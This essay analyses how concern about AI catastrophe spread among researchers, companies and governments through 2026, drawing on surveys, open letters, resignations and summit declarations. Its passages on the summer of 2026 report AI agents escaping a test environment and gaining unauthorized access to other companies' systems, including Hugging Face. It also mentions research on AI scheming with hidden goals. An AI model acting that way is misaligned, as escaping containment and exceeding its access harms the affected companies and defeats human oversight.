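In the life-cycle theory, professions matter mostly in the last stage, but people promoting concern about AI risk built a profession near the beginning. Much of the money for it came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. The largest funder named by the newsletter Transformer is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which put more than $205 million into work on "transformative AI" between January 2024 and late 2025. That is a large sum for a social movement, but it is small by the standards of the AI industry, where training one frontier model in 2025 cost hundreds of millions of dollars in computing alone. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the newsletter's criticism of the field more credible than its praise.

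A recruit might start with a forum or a book, then take advice from 80,000 Hours, which steers people into careers it considers high-impact. The next step is often MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Graduates can join an AI company or a non-profit such as Apollo Research, Redwood Research or METR, which tests frontier models. Some go into government. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, and then became head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, has opened an AI Safety Fellowship, according to a forum post by dschwarz, who runs a forecasting company.

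The size of the resulting field depends on who counts as a member. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 9,634 authors whose relevant papers were all about safety. Only 1,233 of them had written more than one such paper. The smaller number is probably closer to what people mean by a profession. It could be too low, because it leaves out policy staff and anyone who publishes only in blog posts or company reports, or too high, because it includes people who study the robustness of ordinary software and may never think about extinction.

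### Do conviction and knowledge mix?

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognized experts who share causal beliefs and policy aims and advise governments. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) applied it to AI safety. They examined how the community recruits people and produces knowledge at four "sites": career advice and web forums, forecasting of AI progress, safety research papers, and prize competitions. According to a summary by CITP, the Princeton technology policy centre where they worked, they argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one community. The forums attract people who already share the community's moral outlook, these people write the forecasts and papers, and the papers persuade the next recruits. Members then carry the ideas into companies, universities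 and policy organizations.

Critics argue that this culture fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge, so outsiders can't easily tell which of the two a conclusion rests on. A forecaster might believe that preventing extinction matters more than anything else, have friends who agree, and depend on a funder who agrees. The forecast could still be right, but the usual checks on it would be weak.

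Other evidence supports this worry. Transformer cites a paper on research into "scheming", in which AI systems pursue hidden goals. The paper treats the risk as serious but compares the research to the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, in which hopeful researchers read too much into what chimpanzees did. It also notes that a small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the papers that report such behaviour. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has attributed the popularity of one research area partly to the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

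Still, Ahmed and colleagues describe one community without comparing it to others, so they can't show that its fusion of values and technique is unusually strong. Medicine mixes the two as well, and doctors who want to save lives can still run honest trials, so the important question is whether outsiders can check the results.

Insiders concede much of this criticism. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. Asked about the community's mistakes, they most often cited overly theoretical argument and insularity. Researchers who defend their habits mostly appeal to speed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. This explains why people skip peer review, but not what could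 replace it.

Another reply defends the subject itself against critics who have called AI catastrophe purely hypothetical and closer to religion than research. *Big bang, low bar* argues, as a principle of risk management, that the worse an outcome would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good argument for the acknowledgement norm, but it doesn't answer Ahmed's criticism, because a low bar for discussing a danger makes it more important to know how people arrived at their estimates of it.

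### Safety and ethics

AI ethics researchers were a rival group of norm entrepreneurs who framed the problem differently. They study harms that already occur, such as biased hiring software, and ask who gets to decide what a system is for. If AI safety research is simply any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, they belong to the same field as safety researchers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider this definition in *What Is AI Safety?* and find it in tension with how safety researchers and organizations talk.

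Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They filtered 102,329 conference papers with lists of safety and ethics keywords, then with a language model, and kept 6,442. They labelled each author by the balance of keywords in his or her papers, and mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within a group. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% if the labels had been random.

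The divide is real, but Roytburg and Miller's word "schism" seems too strong. By their count, 51% of authors in the network had a mixed record. They stress that the links between the camps are fragile, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths from one camp to the other. But the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the labels at random. Nearly all of this concentration therefore has nothing to do with safety and ethics, and arises because a few prolific people connect much of AI research in general. Conference papers are also weak evidence about public quarrels, where the hostility may well be worse.

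One objection from ethics researchers is that talk of extinction draws money, talent and concern away from people whom AI is harming now. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether it draws away concern. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five news items about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated possible effects of AI.

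Reading about existential risk raised people's estimate of AI's capacity to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, people's ratings of how serious those harms would be fell by 0.42 points out of ten. That drop was just short of significance after correction for multiple tests, and the next experiment did not reproduce it. Every group considered the immediate harms more likely than the existential ones.

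This is good evidence about readers of headlines but much weaker evidence about the original complaint, because a person can worry about two things at once, but grant money and parliamentary time are limited.

### Which frame moves people?

Raising concern is easier than getting people to act on it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 Americans, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Protests have been smaller than one might expect given how common this belief is.

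Two organizations have looked for more effective messages. One, the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. Sixty per cent worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, but AI ranked well below war, climate change and unemployment as a concern. In October the foundation tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three for each of six themes. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

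Forced choices like these show how messages rank against each other, not whether any of them would move someone to act. Each theme also had only three messages, so one odd sentence about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

In a preregistered trial in March 2026, the Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental damage scored 100 on its index, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. The index appears to be relative, with the top harm set at 100, so a score of 14 doesn't necessarily mean that extinction moved few people. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

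Both organizations wanted findings that campaigners could use. Manifund's *how to mobilize people on ai risk experimental message testing*, apparently the funding proposal for the British trial, promises evidence that advocates and funders can apply immediately. This is market research for norm entrepreneurs, but that doesn't make it wrong, and the two groups got the same result for extinction using different methods in different countries.

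One qualification fits the hypothesis that harms with a short causal chain make better norms. In the Seismic test, messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, although international tension at the time may have helped them. *if trying to communicate about ai risks make it vivid* reports a study in which the most compelling story concerned an identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, even though that story was hypothetical and the competing ones came from real news reports. People can evidently respond to a future catastrophe if it involves a weapon and a victim, but loss of control has neither.

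Campaigners could instead talk about jobs and children. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's power unless it joins with constituencies that have their own grievances. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, expects such a coalition to drop existential risk. I think the theory supports Leicht more than its general advice about framing suggests. The campaigners who renamed female circumcision kept the same demand, but a campaign about jobs or chatbots for children would demand different measures, such as retraining or age limits, and could win all of them without affecting whether anyone builds an uncontrollable system.

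### Why they did it

In the theory, norm entrepreneurs act out of altruism and commitment to an idea, and these motives explain the early years well. People who spent the 2000s writing about superintelligence on forums were ridiculed for it and made very little money from it. The story of AI destroying humanity was also circulating before the companies that now tell it existed, which counts against Ball's charge, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that the industry imposed it.

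After that, the motives are harder to judge, because many worried people went to work on the technology. Benthall (2026) notes in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* that the concern helped motivate many founders of AI labs, and that it has returned to the news just as their companies prepare to sell shares. Henry Dunant, by contrast, had no stake in an arms manufacturer. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said in an interview for *Big Picture AI Safety* that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong."

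The founders say that somebody will build powerful AI, so careful people should do it first. A sincere altruist could believe this, but so could someone who wanted to be rich and powerful and preferred not to think of himself that way. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said in the same interviews that outsiders have trouble trusting stated motives that lead to the same results as deliberate power-seeking. Finnemore and Sikkink leave some room for such cases, since they write that norm entrepreneurs often act on a redefined idea of their own interests, not against them. But they had in mind people who come to care about strangers' suffering, not people who also gain equity by acting on their concern.

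Researchers who promote concern about AI risk from inside a company have better access to the most capable models than universities do, but the company controls what they publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications. Another former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI will be are held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

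Resignations are better evidence of motive than statements. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. SmarterArticles reports that days later a senior safety researcher publicly put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. Both warnings may be equally sincere, but Coxon's is stronger evidence of motive because he gave up his job to make it.

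## How far have AI researchers taken up the concern?

Most AI researchers have never signed an open letter about catastrophic risk, let alone resigned over it as Jacob Coxon did. The main evidence about what they think comes from surveys. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley with ties to the AI safety community, has led the longest series. The first survey appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). In 2016 her team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey asked them to suppose that machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", was 5%.

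*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares answers to a question the team asked in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023. The second survey drew its respondents from six venues instead of two.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who answered | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | about 17% | 15% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
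| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Gave an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | not reported | 48% | 38% |
| Wanted society to prioritize safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Many respondents were both hopeful and worried. In 2023, 68% thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, but nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

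### Objections to the surveys

At least 79% of the people invited to each survey did not take part, and researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to think this had little effect. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left when they saw the word "extinction". More importantly, people who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines, and so were unlikely to have taken part to spread alarm, gave the same median answer, 5%.

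That answers the worry about enthusiasts well, but it is less convincing about sceptics who stayed away because they find such questions silly, and AI Impacts knows of a few. Even if every non-respondent thought the risk was negligible, more than 1,500 published researchers still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more in 2023. We can't tell from this what a typical researcher thinks, but the old claim that nobody who works on AI is worried is false.

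The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam who regretted taking part, told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The answers give this complaint some support. In 2023, each respondent also received one of three questions about extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% when the question concerned AI advances in general, but 10% when it concerned people's inability to control AI. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so its median should have been lower.

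In another study, people gave estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of other unlikely events, such as death by lightning. AI Impacts replies that nobody has repeated this result, and that someone who means one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. The reply is reasonable, but "5%" is still best read as "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Comparisons between years are more reliable than the figure, because the question's wording hardly changed.

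O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking for probabilities at all. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take a survey, which included an open question about what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% of respondents named existential risk, fewer than the share who named hype. The most common answers were malicious use, misuse and misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology.

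The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues contradicts Grace's less than it seems to. A researcher who puts a 10% chance on extinction may still worry most about fraud, because fraud is already happening. Some related answers were also coded under other headings, such as "alignment and control" (4%) and "advanced AI" (2%). Adding these, along with disempowerment and vague fears about safety, gives at most 12%, because some answers had more than one code. The response rate was also lower than Grace's. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and the 4,260 responses they analysed come to 4.3% of the people invited. Together, the two surveys suggest that many researchers consider a catastrophe possible but few have it foremost in mind.

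### Did beliefs change, or did people speak up?

A confidential survey comes closer than a signed letter to revealing what Kuran calls a private preference. In Grace's series of surveys, most of the change came between 2016 and the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT and the well-known public warnings. Over that period, the share of researchers who wanted more priority for safety research rose by 19 percentage points, and the median chance they gave to an extremely good outcome halved.

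The 2023 survey went out months after two of those warnings had made headlines. Yet the share of researchers who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more fell, and answers to direct questions about extinction barely changed. If the warnings had persuaded many researchers, these estimates should have risen, so the people who voiced alarm publicly in 2023 seem mostly to have been expressing views they already held.

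This inference is limited because only hundreds of people signed that year's main statement, and a survey of thousands would not detect a change of mind among the most prominent few. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, had believed general AI was decades away but revised that estimate down before he left Google, according to Lichtenberg.

The comparison ends in 2023. AI Impacts ran the survey a fourth time in 2024, but its *FAQ* still lists the results as coming soon. Later studies used different questions and samples. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the frontier companies. That could be because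 company researchers see unreleased models, or because people who expect explosive growth go to work where they think it will happen.

### What researchers signed, 2023 to 2025

The Future of Life Institute published the first of the big public statements in March 2023. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. No leading developer paused. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), he has explained his part in the AI race by saying it would happen even without him.

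The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement followed in May. It referred to the risk of extinction, which sounds more radical than a six-month pause, but it contained no request for the signatories to act. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute again called for restraint, this time for a ban on developing superintelligence until it had strong public support and there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed, along with more than 100,000 others, including celebrities and politicians of the left and right. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, and their companies continued developing AI.

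Company heads therefore signed the statement that expressed a belief, but not the two that called on them to stop doing something. Academics such as Bengio signed all three, but most of them were not developing frontier models.

### The summer of 2026

In 2026, calls for some form of restraint began to come from inside the AI companies. On 4 June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It said its AI, Claude, now wrote more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without much human oversight.

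On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a closed test environment and entered other companies' systems. About a week later, Anthropic announced that its models had also gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. The incidents were small and the companies contained them, but people could now cite them as examples of loss of control, which critics had for years called hypothetical.

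On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It argues that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,224 signatures by the next day, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives 1,324 a few days later. Signatories include Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

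*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count by company from the evening the letter came out.

| Company | Signatures | Staff, according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google's AI staff | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares probably understate support among researchers, since the staff totals appear to cover everyone from engineers to salespeople, and the count was made within hours of publication. The difference between companies is more informative, with Anthropic's share about five times Google's. This may be because people who worry about AI prefer to work at Anthropic, or because signing is easier when the chief executive has signed too.

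Signing the letter was fairly safe for employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, because both companies endorsed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording. The signatures are therefore good evidence of what these employees were willing to say with their employer's approval, but weaker evidence of what they would say without it.

The letter also asks for less than its title might suggest. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, says in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan 2026) that they "don't want a pause", only the option of one. According to thezvi, who approves, the drafters chose "pacing" over "pause" and did not spell out the full extent of the danger so that people with quite different views could sign. The organizers of the 2015 letter had left out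 extinction for the same reason. Nate Soares of MIRI considers this soft-pedalling. He argues that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing would close it, and would not begin a joint statement by praising its benefits for commuters.

The July letter doesn't clearly show people adopting a norm because others had, although Axios called the moment a "historic tipping point". Its signatories may have been reacting separately to the same alarming news, like Weber's pedestrians opening their umbrellas in the rain. But that news cannot be the whole explanation, since Anthropic had asked for much the same thing seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

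### Three resignations

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade ends. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he added that senior people express fear in private but soften their language in the press. If he is right, people at the frontier companies are hiding their opinions in the way Kuran described, and the companies' public statements understate the alarm inside them. Critics suspect instead that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful and to attract favourable regulation.

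His colleagues' subsequent statements support Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct, that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. These statements are unlikely to be advertising, because a company promoting its products would have little reason to announce that it has no plan for controlling them.

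Researchers elsewhere also voiced concern. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano said in a statement that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). The word "now" suggests that his belief had changed, not just his readiness to voice it.

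Others had resigned with similar warnings and drawn far less attention, according to Lichtenberg's comparison of view counts. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, his warning that "the world is in peril" drew about 1 million views in two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days, although he was less senior than Leike.

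Lichtenberg overstates the likeness in calling Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's. Leike complained about one company's priorities, while Coxon said that two companies were risking everyone's lives. Current colleagues also vouched for Coxon in public. But these differences seem too small to explain a hundredfold gap between Coxon and Sharma, who both left the same company with a warning about the whole world.

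An availability cascade explains the gap best, at least among the public. Coxon wrote seven weeks after the July incident, when people could easily recall an AI system getting out of control. Lichtenberg adds that Americans had meanwhile turned against data centres. Polls moved from an even split to majority opposition in February and March 2026, just as Sharma was leaving, and people already angry at AI companies were receptive to the worst claims about them. An information cascade probably also contributed, since most readers could not judge the claim and had reason to defer to Anthropic's own staff. Neither kind of cascade requires many people to have changed their minds, and a view does not even show that someone read to the end.

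The mechanism must have been different inside the companies, because Hubinger and Marks had their own evidence and did not need to copy Coxon. His post may have made it easier for them to say what they already thought. That fits the idea that people were revealing opinions they had hidden, although Hubinger and Marks may have said much the same before to smaller audiences.

In a norm cascade towards restraint, researchers would leave because others had left, or lose the respect of their peers if they stayed. Coxon asked for something like this. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the post in which he urged researchers at the labs to consider whether to put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or to call for different conditions. Hubinger and Marks agreed with his warning but kept their jobs.

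### How each norm stands among researchers

The acknowledgement norm has the most support. Most surveys measure how likely experts think a catastrophe is, but in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) also asked 111 AI experts about proper conduct, namely whether technical researchers *should* be concerned about catastrophic risks. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that they should. Forty-three per cent also said that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. These respondents accept a duty to take the subject seriously without being very worried themselves, which is consistent with the concern being a norm and not only a shared belief.

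Field's sample is small, with a 10% response rate, and about a tenth of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field belonged to. Without them agreement would be a little lower, but academics still averaged almost 4 on a five-point scale. In Grace's 2023 survey, however, 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. The norm is well established at the frontier companies and has majority support outside them, but researchers can still reject it without disgrace. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has openly put the probability of catastrophe at effectively zero.

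Many researchers support precaution, but only in general terms. Besides the 70% who wanted more priority for safety research, O'Donovan and colleagues found that two thirds of researchers would hold the people who create AI systems responsible for their effects. They also cite a survey of 475 members of a leading AI association, in which 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing human-level AI directly. None of these questions mentions testing for dangerous abilities or publishing a safety policy, so the answers show that researchers sympathize with the principle, not that they agree on a rule. Researchers who sympathize may not change what they work on. In 2023 most of Grace's respondents rated the problem of getting AI to do what people really want as at least very important, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work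 on now than other problems in AI.

Opinion on restraint has probably moved the most since then. In Grace's 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said that faster progress would. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in O'Donovan's survey the next year, four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. These were different surveys of different people, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

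It is much easier to prefer that everyone slow down than to slow down oneself. Grace asked respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, and "Pacing the Frontier" asks for tools that would make this true. Nobody has to stop until such tools exist. When Marks explained why companies keep building something they fear, he cited commercial pressure and less responsible competitors. By the landmine test, that explanation is a sign of the restraint norm, but few researchers have done more than explain themselves. Leike, who left OpenAI over safety, signed the July letter two years later as an employee of Anthropic.

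## Have governments passed a tipping point?

Governments have also signed many statements about AI, and their signatures are as hard to interpret as those of researchers. Applying Finnemore and Sikkink's tentative one-third figure requires counting the states that endorsed one of the three norms, not all those that signed some text about AI. Under their theory, it also matters whether the critical states have joined. For AI these are the United States and China, which host nearly all the leading developers. If governments are past a tipping point, they should also be adopting the norm without much domestic pressure.

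### Four summits

The British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three, and each ended with a joint text.

| Summit | Countries that signed | Share of UN members | Critical states | Words on catastrophic risk | Norm supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | 14.5% | Both signed | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Acknowledgement, some precaution |
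| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 | 14% | US signed, China did not | "Severe risks", including models that evade human oversight | Acknowledgement and precaution |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | About 30% | China signed, US refused | None | None of the three |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 | About 45% | Both signed | None | None of the three |

Britain chose which governments to invite to Bletchley, and all 28 that came signed the declaration, so the 14.5% figure is weak evidence of opinion in the other 165 countries.

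The Seoul ministers were more specific, describing severe risks in terms of what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They also agreed to work out the thresholds at which a model would be too dangerous without safeguards. This is the best support for the precaution norm in any of the four texts, but China, which sent a delegation, did not sign.

The Paris statement was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable. The United States and Britain both refused to sign it, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance criticized "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech there. The British refusal was not a vote against AI safety, because the government's complaint was that the statement gave too little clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

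Of the four summits, only New Delhi produced a declaration backed by more than 65 states, one third of the UN's members. That declaration is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI through voluntary schemes, and it does not mention catastrophic risk.

The number of signatories roughly doubled once the organizers dropped the subject. An American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI drew even wider support in March 2024, when the UN General Assembly adopted it with the backing of all 193 members. But the resolution was mainly about using AI for development, and a government could support it without any opinion on whether AI might escape human control, so this support doesn't show that the norm tipped.

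Only two of the four summit texts, those from Bletchley and New Delhi, have both US and Chinese signatures, and only Bletchley's mentions catastrophe. None of the four supports the restraint norm, because none contains a request to delay or give up building anything.

### The retreat of 2025

The G7, a group of rich democracies, moved even further from AI safety in June 2025. Its leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity that does not contain the word "safety" (Kraus 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). Two years earlier, the G7 had drawn up a code of conduct that covered tests for biological threats and for models that replicate themselves.

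A missing word is weak evidence, since governments can discuss a danger under another name. But Kraus also looked for specific harms and found no mention of deepfake fraud or AI-assisted biological threats. The leaders worried mainly about strain on power grids and people being left out of the AI boom.

Kraus considers the Trump administration the most important cause. The administration thought regulation would hold back American companies and resented foreign rules that applied to them. Some Republicans also suspected "AI safety" was a polite name for left-wing social policy. In April 2025 Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, accused a non-profit of using safety standards as a cover for what he called "Biden-era censorship".

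Cruz's suspicion had some basis, because the G7 code also dealt with misinformation, diversity and climate change. Officials had included the danger of biological weapons, which almost nobody disputes, in the same code as subjects on which Americans were bitterly divided, and this gave an administration that disliked part of the code a reason to distrust all of it.

Kraus suggests that foreign leaders who wanted to avoid a quarrel with Trump then hesitated to press for AI policies he disliked. The threshold model predicts this when one state has much more influence than the rest. If many governments signed in 2023 partly because the United States had, they would lose interest when it did.

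France does not fit this account, because it changed its position before Trump's election. It had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose models, but in late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in arguing that companies should regulate themselves. By then France had a promising AI company, Mistral. All three governments had just acknowledged a possible catastrophe by signing the Bletchley Declaration, so their opposition to binding rules on the models concerned is close to a textbook case of rhetorical adoption.

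The retreat was more complete in leaders' statements than in officials' work. Kraus lists several projects that continued through 2025, including joint testing by government safety institutes, an international scientific report on AI safety and a first AI dialogue between Britain and China. He regards them as exceptions, but they suggest that some officials still took the danger seriously after their leaders had stopped talking about it.

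### The return of the subject in September 2026

The OpenAI agents that escaped from a test in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In September, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew attention from politicians and the public. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that Darren Jones, a former British minister, responded by calling for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, though he said he did not want a ban. He said opinions ranged from the end of humanity to marketing hype before a share sale, and concluded that "Either way, governments must now step in." Jones was following the acknowledgement norm without claiming to know whether the danger was real.

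On 21 September, as the UN General Assembly was opening, Norway and Finland published an appeal from 22 leaders. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the full text and the names. One of the 22 is the president of the European Commission and two are Finnish, so the leaders represent 20 countries, about 10% of UN members. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the number as 21 countries.

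The leaders asked that companies be required to test their models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They also asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance, and bring states together when AI passes certain levels of ability.

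This statement of the precaution norm is clear, and stronger than Bletchley's because it calls for mandatory testing. The leaders wrote that AI must remain under human control, but they did not ask anyone to stop if control proves impossible, so this is not a call for restraint.

The Future of Life Institute welcomed the appeal under the headline "World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race", which makes the appeal sound more radical than it is. In the same *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), the institute's president asked for much more than the appeal did, including licences, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to self-improving AI.

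Two days later, France convened a Security Council session on AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that both asked governments to set safeguards. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also spoke. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a new UN scientific panel on AI, called the dangers "real and imminent".

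Britain and France spoke in favour of international rules. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said of the company heads' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He promised to make control of AI central to the G20, a group of large economies, when Britain leads it in 2027. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said that the international community must now regulate AI. Yet neither country was among the 20 countries that signed the appeal two days earlier, so the list of signatories leaves out some of the precaution norm's most active supporters.

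The United States refused. Trump had already told the General Assembly that the country would reject efforts to control AI while it tried to win the race with China. At the council, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to build new global governance.

Kratsios denied that the concern justified a pause at all, so he was disputing whether the restraint norm is valid. The American officials who defended keeping landmines in Korea had argued instead that Korea was a special case. The American government has conceded less to the restraint norm than AI companies that say they would slow down if their rivals did.

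China took a third position. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forming a technological "clique" that forces other countries to take sides, and he promoted open-source models, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Open-source models are hard to reconcile with some versions of precaution, because a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, even if someone later finds that the model has a dangerous ability.

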